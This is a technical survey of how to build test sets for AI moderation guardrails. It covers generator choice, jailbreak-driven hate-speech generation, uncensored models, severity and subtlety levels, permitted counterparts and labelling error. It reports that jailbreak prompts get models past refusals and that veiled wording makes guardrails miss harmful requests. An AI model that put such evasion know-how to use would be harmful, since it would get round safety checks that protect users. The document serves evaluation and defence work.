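In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study of hate speech written by language models and added three newer models. They gave each model six instructions about each of 34 identity groups. They sent every instruction on its own and inside two "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to get a model past its refusals, and ran each version three times, for a total of 1,836 outputs per model. Only half of the instructions asked for something negative, so a model that always complied would write 918 hateful texts.

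| Model | Hateful texts, original study | Hateful texts, 2026 repeat | Refusals, 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

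The zeros for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS look reliable, because the language model's labels matched human labels on all 100 outputs that the team checked from each. Anyone can download GPT-OSS, so a model's being open doesn't mean it will write violations. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, and current chat models may behave differently.

The high counts are less certain. Across all nine models, the labelling model's labels matched people's on 87.6% of the checked outputs, and about a fifth of the texts it labelled hateful were not hateful. Mistral's count is also higher than 918, so at least 335 of its "hateful" texts came from instructions that didn't ask for anything negative. Either the jailbreak prompts made the model write hateful texts, or the labels are wrong. In both cases, a tester can't tell from the instruction whether the resulting text is hateful.

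Jailbreak prompts produced 4,320 of the 5,054 hateful texts. Without them, the nine models wrote 734 in 5,508 attempts. A generator that needs a jailbreak is a poor choice for building tests because the jailbreak also changes the text's style. Becker and colleagues found profanity even in jailbroken outputs that weren't hateful. Jailbreaks also stop working. Only one of the two still worked on GPT-3.5, which explains much of the fall in its count of hateful texts.

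A downloaded model stays the same, so another tester can use it years later, but the results may still differ. A repeat of the original study used the same versions of Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, yet all four produced more hateful texts, and OPT's count more than doubled. The different labelling method probably explains part of the increase, since OPT's outputs had the most labelling errors.

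A model's willingness to write violations also depends on the subject. Hui and colleagues asked six families of open models for hate speech and for political texts targeting public figures, and measured how many outputs were valid examples. The larger Llama 2 model succeeded at least 85% of the time on political texts but at most 10% of the time on hate speech. Gemma succeeded at least 50% of the time on political texts but refused to write any hate speech. Only Mistral and Vicuna did well on both. Mistral reached at least 85% on each, while Vicuna reached at least 85% on hate speech and 70% on political texts. These models date from 2022 to 2024, so their ranking is of little use now. But a tester should still try a generator on several kinds of rule, because success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

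### Willing models don't always write well

Mistral and Vicuna wrote hate speech readily, but Hui and colleagues found much of it blunt and repetitive. GPT-4's texts were more varied and nuanced. A tester who used only crude insults would learn little about whether a guardrail catches veiled ones.

The team then trained Mistral further on examples of hate speech, violence and sexual content. To measure the effect, they trained a small classifier on its output and calculated the classifier's F1 score. The score rose from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech, where GPT-4's output gave 0.628. For self-harm, which was not among the training examples, the score fell from 0.560 to 0.541. This suggests that further training helps most with subjects for which the tester already has examples.

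In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) compared generators in a similar way. They replaced half of the training data from four hate speech datasets with generated text, then trained two standard classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the result. The scores below are F1 for the hateful classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four datasets and five runs.

| Source of the added text | BERT | RoBERTa |
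|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral, shown five real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Mistral, shown no examples | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |

Adding text from GPT-4.1-nano gave worse results than adding none. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such models write fluent but diluted text. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Mistral did clearly better than GPT-4o when it had real examples to imitate, but only about as well without them, so the examples may matter as much as the safety training. The GPT models also received a different style of prompt.

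In the paper's own method, the chat model writes only neutral sentences, and small separate generators learn to write toxic ones that differ from them. This gave the best average of any generated text, at 46.7 and 48.4. But the generators first have to learn from real, labelled examples of each kind of toxicity, so the method doesn't suit a newly written rule.

### Uncensored models don't reliably break the rule

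PAM, Fatehkia and colleagues' method for turning a policy into training data for a moderation filter, provides figures on whether a model that doesn't refuse will write the violations it is asked for.

The team started from 17 rules, on subjects from general safety to food allergies. Nine models wrote questions that a user might ask. Five were ordinary (GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large) and four were uncensored (three Dolphin models and WizardLM). Qwen2.5 then checked the questions and rewrote about 2%, for example where a model had left a blank such as "[religion]". Ordinary models wrote answers that followed the rule, and the four uncensored models wrote answers that were supposed to break it. Finally, a panel of judge models scored every answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance).

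If the uncensored models had written violations as the team asked, their scores would be close to 1. The Dolphin models averaged between 1.95 and 2.75, depending on the rule, and WizardLM averaged 3.5. The team later converted human ratings on the same scale into yes/no labels and counted 3 or lower as a violation, so WizardLM's average would count as complying with the rule.

The average doesn't show what went wrong. WizardLM may have written many mild violations, or a mixture of severe ones and harmless answers. Some answers may also have been off topic. The judges could mark a rule as not applicable, which counted as a 5 in training. A model that rarely refuses can still misunderstand a rule or write a bland answer.

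This did little harm to PAM, because the filter learned from the judges' scores, not from what the team had asked for. Fatehkia and colleagues even considered the spread useful, since they wanted both severe and slight violations. But a tester who labelled all of WizardLM's answers as violations would get many labels wrong.

### What happened without the uncensored models

Fatehkia and colleagues also had safety-aligned models write the violations in place of the uncensored ones, trained a new filter on the result, and compared its scores with the average ratings of three people. In a separate run, they kept the uncensored models' answers but removed the questions those models had written. The table gives the mean error, which is the average distance between the filter's score and the human average on the five-point scale.

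| Rule | Full method | Aligned models write the violations | No questions from uncensored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content for under-13s | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Respect for vegan diets | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Cultural norms | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Medical advice | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.98 |

With aligned models writing the violations, the error rose for all four rules, but by only 0.01 for two of them. The team reports a single run for each setting, so differences that small could easily be chance. The increases for cultural norms and medical advice are more convincing. Other choices mattered more, though. Using a single judge model instead of the panel changed the medical error from 0.99 to 0.75, twice the effect of switching to aligned models. Removing the uncensored models' questions raised the error for two rules and lowered it slightly for the other two.

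The medical result may reflect shared style rather than the quality of the violations. WizardLM wrote many of the answers in the medical test, so a filter trained on WizardLM's text may have learned its style. But WizardLM also wrote many of the answers for the under-13 and vegan tests, where the error barely changed, and no uncensored model contributed to the cultural test, where the error rose. Shared style is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. The aligned models' violations may also have been too mild because the models kept adding disclaimers and advice to see a doctor, which the medical rule requires.

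The experiment is still weak evidence for test builders, because it measures how useful the texts are for training. A filter can learn from a softened violation if the judges score it accurately. In a test, the softened text replaces a severe one, so the tester never finds out whether the guardrail would have caught the severe one. The judges' scores for the aligned models' attempts would be more useful.

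The rules were also mild. An ordinary chat model will readily recommend a honey cake to a vegan, so using an uncensored model would avoid few refusals. None of the four rules was specifically about threats or hate speech, which aligned models refuse to write most often. Uncensored models probably have a larger advantage there, but this experiment can't confirm it.

### Keeping only what the model didn't refuse

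The general method Kang and colleagues describe uses less safety-aligned or uncensored models, but for finance and law they used o4-mini, an ordinary OpenAI model from 2025. It wrote five forbidden and five permitted requests for each rule, then reworded the forbidden ones to make their purpose less obvious. To create conversations, the team sent these requests back to o4-mini and discarded any refusals.

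Discarding refusals is reasonable if the test needs harmful replies, but it changes the mix of requests that remain. Suppose o4-mini receives 100 blatant and 100 subtle requests, and refuses 90 of the blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones (these numbers are invented). The test is left with 10 blatant and 70 subtle conversations. A guardrail that catches 95% of blatant cases and 60% of subtle ones would have a recall of about 0.78 on the original mix but about 0.64 on what is left, only because o4-mini refused more of the blatant requests.

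Selection can also make the labels wrong, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. For instance, o4-mini might answer a disguised question about insider trading with general information about the law. Labeling that conversation unsafe may be fair if the label is based on the request, but not if the guardrail has to judge the reply.

Refusals remove the most conversations under the rules that o4-mini recognises best. If it refuses every request under a rule, the test will have no conversations for that rule, though it can still include the requests. The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of refusals for each rule so that readers can see the gaps. A tester could also send the refused requests to a less aligned model, check its replies, and keep the harmful ones.

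### How to choose

The best way to choose is a small trial on the tester's own rules. The tester picks a few rules of different kinds, asks each candidate model for perhaps 100 violations, and has people read the results. Two numbers matter at the start: the refusal rate, and the violation rate, meaning the share of the remaining texts that really break the rule. Two invented models show why the tester needs both:

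| | Refusals | Real violations | Texts that break no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 57 | 38 |
| Model B | 40 | 57 | 3 |

Both models produce 57 usable violations. Model B's labels need almost no checking, but its 40 refusals probably include most of the severe cases, which checking can't recover. Careful checking can remove model A's mistakes. A tester who can do this checking should therefore usually prefer model A, provided that its violations are severe and varied enough.

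The people reading the trial texts should also check the quality of the writing. They can count near-copies, note how many violations rely on the same few insults, and mark texts that sound like a chatbot. For mild rules, such as the gardening forum's ban on selling plants, an ordinary model may well write better examples and will rarely refuse.

The language of the test examples also limits the choice of model. Fatehkia and colleagues found few uncensored models that could write Arabic, so they generated everything in English and had Qwen2.5 translate it. Qwen2.5 refused to translate some of the unsafe texts, so they used Google Translate for those. Three bilingual reviewers rated both translators well on 200 examples, with average scores of 4.38 for Qwen2.5 and 4.57 for Google. One of the few serious errors turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion", and poems lost some of their quality.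 Translation would probably weaken insults and slang too, so if no suitable model exists for a language, a tester should have native speakers write at least some of the violations.

Using several generators is also safer than using one. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points out that training data for guardrails often takes its safe replies from aligned models and its harmful replies from unaligned ones. In one of the paper's two datasets, no reply was both a refusal and harmful. In the other, such replies made up 0.26% of the examples with harmful prompts. Guardrails trained on such data can mistake the wording of a refusal for a sign of safety. A test built the same way would hide this weakness, because a guardrail could score well by recognising which model wrote the text.

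To avoid this, each generator should write both violations and permitted texts. Fatehkia and colleagues did this for their vegan test, where WizardLM and Gemma each wrote both kinds of answers. At least one generator should cover every rule. If an ordinary model writes all the advertising posts and an uncensored model writes all the threats, a difference in recall between the two rules may reflect only the difference between the generators.

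The tester should record which model and version wrote each text and report the guardrail's scores separately for each generator. Becker and colleagues found that hate speech detectors' scores varied depending on which model wrote the text, so an overall score can depend heavily on how many texts each generator contributed.

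## Controlling how severe and how subtle the violations are

Once a generator writes valid violations, the tester has to decide how harmful they should be and how openly they should break the rule. These are separate choices. A post can break the gardening forum's rule against asking for home addresses in all four combinations:

| | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | A member asks another for her address so that he can post her some seeds. | A member asks which house on her street has the sunflowers, so that he can leave some seeds there. |
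| Serious harm | A man she has blocked demands her address and says she will regret ignoring him. | The same man asks her friends which bus she takes and what she can see from her window. |

If every severe example in a test is also blatant, a guardrail can catch them all by reacting to threatening words, and the tester won't learn whether it also catches severe violations that are worded subtly. Wording affects detection even when the harm stays the same. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) kept the aim of harmful requests fixed and varied only how plainly they stated it, and every text guardrail flagged more of them as the wording became blunter. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated more nuanced queries, and guardrails missed these more often than queries written by people.

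*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates severity from subtlety in a test of chat models that accept images. Each example has a harm score from 0 to 10 and separate "stealth" levels for the text and the image. GPT-4o scored only the versions with openly harmful text, and the veiled versions were given the same scores on the grounds that the same intent does the same harm. This is reasonable for requests, since someone who gets the answer can do the same damage however they asked. It works less well for posts, because a veiled insult may hurt less than an open one, so testers who rewrite posts should rescore them.

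### Asking for a range

The easiest way to get variety is to ask one generator for a mixture. Kang and colleagues requested ten examples at a time for a rule, some blatant and some veiled, and told the generator not to label which was which. Labels inside the posts would have revealed the answer to the guardrail, but the team could have stored them separately or requested the two kinds separately. Without labels, nobody can split the results by subtlety or check how many of the posts were veiled.

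According to the paper, the examples also vary in severity, but the published instruction specifies only different degrees of subtlety. A generator may vary the severity anyway, though nothing in the method ensures it.

Kang and colleagues do report one result by severity, based on the EU AI Act's own distinctions. They treated practices the law bans outright as severe and less strictly regulated ones as milder. When they added text designed to mislead the guardrails, the guardrails held up better on the banned practices. But this compares different rules, which also differ in subject and wording, so it doesn't show whether a guardrail that catches severe violations of one rule also catches mild violations of the same rule.

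Rewording requests to disguise them produces labels for subtlety with little extra work. If testers keep both the original and the disguised version of a request, such as those o4-mini wrote for finance and law, they have a matched pair and know which one is meant to be subtler.

### Scoring the texts afterwards

A tester can also let the generator write freely and sort the results later, as Fatehkia and colleagues did with their scores from 1 to 5. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted existing texts this way to build a benchmark of 2,000 requests and 2,000 chatbot exchanges in five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A language model proposed a tier for each text and gave its reasons, then people checked and corrected the label. This raised each annotator's speed from roughly 25 texts an hour to 90. At that speed, one pass over 100,000 violations would take about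 1,100 hours instead of 4,000.

People may accept a proposed label too readily, so Ding and colleagues also had people label 1,000 texts from scratch and compared three judge models' labels with theirs. The best judge matched people's labels on 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of replies, and GPT-5 matched them on just over half of each. The judge scores still ranked the texts much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.83 for requests and 0.81 for replies, where 1 means an identical order. So a judge can sort texts roughly from mild to severe, but the exact tier it assigns is often wrong.

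*SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for Southeast Asia, handles doubtful cases by averaging. A model assigns probabilities to five levels from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the weighted average decides the final label. If the probability is split equally between "sensitive" (0.5) and "sensitive-harmful" (0.75), the text scores 0.625 and is labelled sensitive. But a text scores 0.5 both when the model rates it as definitely borderline and when the probability is split equally between completely safe and completely harmful. A severe violation in innocent wording could easily produce such a split, and the average would make it look mild.

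Scoring also can't supply what the generator didn't write, so severe violations may still be too rare to test.

### BingoGuard and its levels

Yin and colleagues took the most controlled approach, with written definitions of each level and separate generators for the levels. BingoGuard covers 11 topics: violent crime, sex-related crime, sexual content, hate and discrimination, non-violent illegal activities, profanity, privacy invasion, intellectual property, self-harm, misinformation and weapons. The team worked with ethics specialists to choose seven dimensions that make a chatbot's reply more or less harmful:

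| Dimension | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Educates | Aims to cause harm |
| Content | Discusses the harmful behaviour | Gives instructions for it or encourages it |
| Impact | Targets one person | Targets a group or society |
| Context | Harmful only on some readings | Harmful on every reading |
| Subjectivity | Reports facts | Gives opinions |
| Attitude | Warns against the harm | Supports it |
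| Graphic detail | Absent | Present |

For each topic, the team turned these dimensions into a severity rubric that describes what belongs at each level. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. For privacy invasion, a level 1 reply discusses the threat, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed ones, and level 4 gives instructions that someone could act on. The harm also spreads from individuals to groups between levels 3 and 4.

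The context dimension mixes severity with subtlety. If a reply has several readings, annotators must rate it by the least harmful one. For example, "coke" may mean the drug or the drink, so an ambiguous reply about it gets the lower level. A veiled reply will therefore tend to get a lower level than an open one, even if it would do as much harm. BingoGuard's levels are useful for comparing mild and severe replies, but they can't fill the bottom right cell of the address table.

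The team started with a reply to each harmful request and had chat models rewrite it for each of the four levels. The rewrites didn't always match the intended level, so people compared them with the rubrics and kept 273, 502, 499 and 459 replies for levels 1 to 4. The team took the 988 test items from these replies and used the rest to fine-tune a separate generator for each level. These generators wrote the replies for the training data, and each reply was automatically labeled with the level of the generator that wrote it.

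The test items therefore didn't come from the level-specific generators, so the test's good quality doesn't show that those generators hit their intended levels. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some generated replies were harmless. When they replaced easy training examples with harder ones, they undid the change if all of their moderation models classified the new reply as safe. That is sensible for training data, but in a test the same filter would remove the violations that all of the models miss.

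### How well people agree on the levels

On the 200 test items that several people labelled independently, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If annotators used the four levels equally often, two of them would agree by chance 25% of the time, so this kappa would correspond to agreement about 65% of the time:

0.25 + 0.53 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.65

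Kappa treats all disagreements alike, whether someone confuses level 4 with level 3 or with level 1. Krippendorff's ordinal alpha, which gives more weight to distant disagreements, was higher at 0.67. This suggests people mostly disagreed about neighbouring levels. A large difference between a guardrail's scores on levels 1 and 4 is therefore meaningful, but a small difference between levels 3 and 4 may not be.

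Assigning the severity levels was harder for a general-purpose language model. GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 54.3 out of 100, even after seeing five examples. BingoGuard's own moderation model reached 78.4, but it had been trained on data made with the same rubrics.

### Detection by level

The table gives the percentage of replies at each level that four of the moderation models flagged as unsafe.

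| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

Most of the difference lies between levels 1 and 3. Llama Guard 3 did two points worse at level 4 than at level 3. Yin and colleagues suspect that such models were trained mostly on severe examples, but the drop could also be chance.

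A guardrail's confidence was only weakly related to severity. Llama Guard 3's average probability for "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every severity level. (This average presumably covers only the replies it flagged, since it missed nine in ten at level 1.) Among 279 requests with more than one reply in the test, ranking the replies by Llama Guard 3's confidence gave a different order from ranking them by severity for 56 requests. With BingoGuard's confidence, the order differed for 80. Raising the confidence threshold is therefore an unreliable way to let mild texts through while still blocking severe ones.

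Some newer guardrails estimate severity directly. FlexGuard gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and the operator chooses the cutoff. The guardrail in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also judges images. It combines five ordered safety levels with a continuous score that can separate examples within a level.

### How the mix changes the score

Because detection depends so much on severity, the overall score depends on how many examples of each level a test contains. Suppose three testers run Llama Guard 3 on tests with different mixes, and it catches each level at the rates in the table above:

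| Share of levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | (10.2 + 46.4 + 77.3 + 75.3) / 4 | 52.3% |
| 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 1.02 + 4.64 + 30.92 + 30.12 | 66.7% |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 4.08 + 18.56 + 7.73 + 7.53 | 37.9% |

So one guardrail gets three scores, with the highest almost 29 points above the lowest. Its published overall score of 58.6% comes from another mix, skewed towards the higher levels.

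Testers who don't control the mix have the same problem without noticing it. A generator that softens its violations produces something like the third row, and one that writes mostly extreme texts produces something like the second. If a tester switches generators between two versions of a test, the guardrail may seem to improve when only the mix has changed.

### Newer guardrails

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o date from 2024. Ding and colleagues provide more recent results by severity, but they report F1 scores rather than detection rates for each level. They drew the line between safe and unsafe at three points in their five tiers. The strict setting counts everything above benign as unsafe, the moderate setting also counts low-severity texts as safe, and the loose setting counts only high and extreme texts as unsafe. Scores are F1 multiplied by 100. The last row follows from the benchmark's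 composition.

| Guardrail | Requests: strict | Moderate | Loose | Replies: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

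Ding and colleagues conclude that guardrails become unreliable when the threshold for calling a text unsafe changes. This is partly right, but the share of unsafe texts also falls from 50% in the strict setting to 25% in the loose one, which alone lowers F1. The F1 of a guardrail with a constant recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.10 would drop from 0.84 to 0.76, about half of Qwen3Guard's drop on requests.

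Llama Guard 3's scores in the strict setting are exactly what a guardrail would get by flagging everything. Ding and colleagues chose a threshold for each setting on separate validation data, and the best strict threshold for this model probably did flag everything.

On replies, Qwen3Guard's score rises by ten points from the strict setting to the loose one, even though the share of unsafe texts falls, which should lower the score. The most likely reason is that Qwen3Guard misses many low-severity replies, which only the strict setting counts as violations. If so, this 2025 guardrail has much the same weakness that Yin and colleagues found in older ones.

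### Whether the mildest level is a violation at all

Many policies would allow most of BingoGuard's level 1 replies, so a guardrail that detects only 10% of them isn't necessarily performing badly. Level 1 includes official statistics, news reports without graphic detail and, under weapons, mentions of toy guns. Even level 2 includes replies to people who want to protect themselves from data leaks. A guardrail that flags 20% of level 1 may be too sensitive.

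Yin and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When they included level 1 replies as unsafe examples, their model did better on their own test but worse on other benchmarks, perhaps because other policies treat such replies as safe. They left level 1 out of the training data for the safe/unsafe decision, which probably explains part of BingoGuard's low score there.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much benchmarks differ in how they label such cases. Qwen3Guard has a middle class called "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The 8B model's F1 on requests from the Aegis benchmark was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation set it was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The team found controversial training examples by looking for texts that stricter and more lenient models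 labeled differently. This can happen because a text is mild or because its meaning is hard to see, so the class doesn't measure only severity.

Including or excluding level 1 can change which guardrail has the higher overall score. With equal weight on all four of BingoGuard's levels, GPT-4o catches 69.1% and ShieldGemma 68.1%. Without level 1, ShieldGemma catches 85.9% and GPT-4o 85.1%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

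It is best to report a separate score for each level, along with the level's definition. Unlike a single overall score, this lets an operator ignore the levels that its own policy allows and weight the others by how often they occur on its platform.

Testers have an easier time when they start from a written rule, because even the mildest violation must break that rule. A text that only comes close belongs with the permitted texts.

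To separate severity from subtlety, a tester can make four requests for each rule, one for each combination of the two in the address table, and record the intended combination separately from the text. People then label both properties without seeing the requests. With 100 violations per rule, each combination has 25. If a guardrail catches 80% of the violations in one combination, the measured rate will typically be off by eight percentage points. This is precise enough to show that a guardrail catches nearly all blatant threats and only half of the veiled ones, but too rough to rank two similar guardrails on a single combination.

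## Adding permitted examples and checking the labels

If a test contains only violations, a guardrail that flags everything gets a perfect score, and one that flags too much also scores well. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on roughly equal numbers of forbidden and permitted texts. The table shows four of the results for rules from the International Baccalaureate, an international school programme, averaged over three risk categories.

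| Guardrail | Forbidden texts flagged (recall) | Permitted texts flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 84.2% | 38.8% |
| MDJudge 2 | 70.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Granite Guardian flags the most violations, and the small Llama Guard flags three times as many as the large one. But the small Llama Guard flags permitted texts as often as forbidden ones, so it does no better than guessing. Its F1 is still higher than the large model's (0.47 versus 0.24), so a tester has to check the false positive rate directly.

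### Permitted texts made by small edits

Kang and colleagues produced most of their permitted texts by having a model edit the forbidden ones into safe counterparts. The model changes a text's purpose to something harmless, such as education, defence, raising awareness or satire. It keeps the subject and as much of the wording as it can, and it may not add a disclaimer.

The gardening forum's rule against asking members for their home address could produce this pair:

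- Violation: "Anna, what's your home address? I'd like to post you some seeds."
- Safe counterpart: "Anna, if someone wants your home address to post you some seeds, don't put it on here."

A guardrail that reacts to the words "home address" treats both posts alike. To get both right, it has to recognise that only the first writer is asking for the address. A tester can also count a pair as a success only when the guardrail flags the violation and passes its counterpart, so that a guardrail that flags everything scores zero.

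The edit can fail, though. Another version might read, "Anna, what's your home address? I'm collecting examples for a talk on online privacy." The purpose is now educational, but the post still asks for the address, which breaks the rule. Changing the purpose works for rules about intent, such as a ban on harassment, but not for rules that forbid an act whatever the reason. Kang and colleagues' published instructions for these edits include the forbidden text but not the rule it breaks, so the model has to infer which kind of rule applies.

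For social media, the team also added a chatbot request (a question or instruction) to each post. The instructions for writing these requests required unsafe posts to stay unsafe, but didn't require the same consistency for permitted posts. A mild complaint about a neighbour could become harassment if the request is for the chatbot to make it nastier.

### Permitted texts written separately

In the finance and law domains, o4-mini wrote the permitted and forbidden requests separately, then reworded only the forbidden ones to make them sound beneficial. The tests used the reworded versions, so a moderation model may be able to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones by their style.

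This probably didn't help the guardrails in the original tests, because they hadn't been trained on these requests. The pleasant wording may even have made them less accurate. The risk is greater when developers train on the public dataset. A guardrail could learn to flag requests that stress their benefits to society, and then do well on the test without learning any financial rule. Rewording the permitted requests in the same way would remove most of this difference.

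*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), from a JPMorgan team, describes a method for training small guardrails in which one model writes forbidden queries and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real user queries. All the machine-written queries were forbidden and all the real ones were harmless, so a model could easily confuse a text's source with its label. When the team let a model improve the discriminator's instructions, the instructions drifted from separating real text from synthetic text to separating safe text from harmful text, and the team had to freeze them. A guardrail trained on such data could make the opposite mistake and learn to detect machine-written text instead of forbidden content.

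Kang and colleagues also wrote permitted requests separately for the EU AI Act and the GDPR. Their instructions encouraged sensitive topics and alarming words in the permitted requests, but subtlety in many of the forbidden ones. A guardrail that reacts mainly to words could therefore flag more permitted requests than forbidden ones. These examples are good at exposing word-matching, but the false positive rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because few real users fill harmless requests with alarming words.

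Some of the permitted conversations for these regulations pair a harmful request with a reply that avoids it without saying so. The label "safe" is correct if the guardrail evaluates only the reply, but a guardrail that evaluates the whole conversation may be right to flag the request.

### Which permitted texts to include

The choice of permitted texts also affects how well a guardrail catches forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guardrails that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical weapons. The team wrote one list of forbidden categories and one of permitted categories, such as high-school chemistry, and had a helpful-only model generate texts for both.

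To measure the effect of the permitted list, the researchers trained the guardrails again without the texts generated from it. Both versions learned from the same fixed pool of harmless texts, so they differed only in the texts written for the permitted categories. Including those texts improved robustness, the guardrails' ability to block attacks, by over 40%.

The team thinks the permitted texts help a guardrail learn the boundary between permitted and prohibited content, and help developers set the threshold for blocking. If a guardrail can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry, it will give both high scores. Its operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets more real attacks through.

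In a further experiment, the team removed one group of permitted texts at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless texts on other subjects, or harmful texts on other subjects, such as planning a bank robbery. The last group counts as permitted because these guardrails only check for chemical weapons. Removing any group made the guardrails worse, especially the one that checks the chatbot's replies. If a guardrail has to identify which rule a text breaks, a tester should likewise include texts that break a different rule.

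These were training experiments, so they don't show how many permitted texts a test needs. They do suggest that ordinary harmless text is not enough, and that someone should deliberately choose permitted subjects close to the prohibited ones, as HaloGuard's developers did with their lists of easily confused subjects. Sharma and colleagues also found in early experiments that adding categories a previous version had wrongly blocked could reduce false alarms. Testers could also draw on such mistakes, for example by turning users' complaints about blocked messages into new permitted examples.

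The false positive rate depends heavily on which permitted texts a test contains. Sharma and colleagues measured their guardrails on several kinds:

| Permitted text | Blocked by the guardrails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Real users' chemistry questions | 3.4% more, on top of the chatbot's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from the MMLU exam benchmark | 1.5% |
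| Harder chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark | 26.05% |

A test that contains only close counterparts is more like the last row. It is useful for comparing guardrails, but it will overstate how often ordinary users get blocked. A tester should add a sample of ordinary permitted texts and report the two rates separately.

Permitted examples that closely resemble violating ones are also harder to label correctly. Sharma and colleagues left one source of training data out of their later guardrails because its "benign" examples were so similar to the forbidden categories that they added noise.

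### What wrong labels do to the score

A generator asked for a violation doesn't always write one, as WizardLM's answers in PAM showed. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write attacks for their training data, many of the successful attacks produced replies that didn't answer the harmful question, and training on these attacks made the guardrails worse. The team then kept only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question.

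In a test, wrong labels distort the score directly. Suppose 1,000 texts carry the label "unsafe", but 100 of them break no rule. A guardrail catches 90% of true violations and flags 5% of compliant texts:

- True violations flagged: 0.90 × 900 = 810
- Compliant texts flagged: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Measured recall: (810 + 5) / 1,000 = 81.5%

The guardrail loses 8.5 points of recall, almost entirely for being right about the compliant texts.

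The wrong labels distort comparisons even when every guardrail is tested on the same texts, because they favour guardrails that flag too much. Suppose a second guardrail catches only 88% of true violations and flags 60% of the compliant texts. It flags 792 + 60 = 852 texts, for a measured recall of 85.2%. This is higher than the first guardrail's score, even though the second catches fewer true violations and flags more compliant texts.

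Errors among the permitted texts can be even more misleading. If 100 of 1,000 "safe" counterparts still break the rule, the first guardrail flags 45 of the 900 permitted texts and 90 of the 100 violations. Its measured false positive rate is 13.5%, although the true rate is 5%.

Kang and colleagues don't report any human check of their labels, either in the main text or in their account of how they built the dataset. In the paper's checklist, they say the work involved no crowdsourcing or research with human subjects. Members of the team may have read some of the texts, but without a published error rate, readers can't adjust the scores for labeling errors.

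Comparing the guardrails gives some indirect evidence about the labels. In one of the three International Baccalaureate categories, Granite Guardian (3B) flagged 62% of the permitted texts. Those flags could be false alarms, or the edits could have failed. MDJudge 2 caught 86% of the forbidden texts in that category but flagged only 2% of the permitted ones, so most of Granite Guardian's flags were probably false alarms.

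### Scoring with several judges

The usual alternative to trusting the generator is to use an LLM judge. PAM used a panel of three (Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Command-R). Fatehkia and colleagues gave the judges a rubric for each rule that describes what deserves each score on the five-point scale. A model helped write the rubrics, and people reviewed them. The judges scored each exchange separately, and the average of their scores became its label.

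The team then compared the judges' scores with those of its three human raters on the four tests, which it calls PAMBench. The raters used separately written rubrics. The table shows intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 means identical scores and values near 0 mean almost no agreement.

| Rule | People with each other | Averaged judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Content for under-13s | 0.47 | 0.61 |
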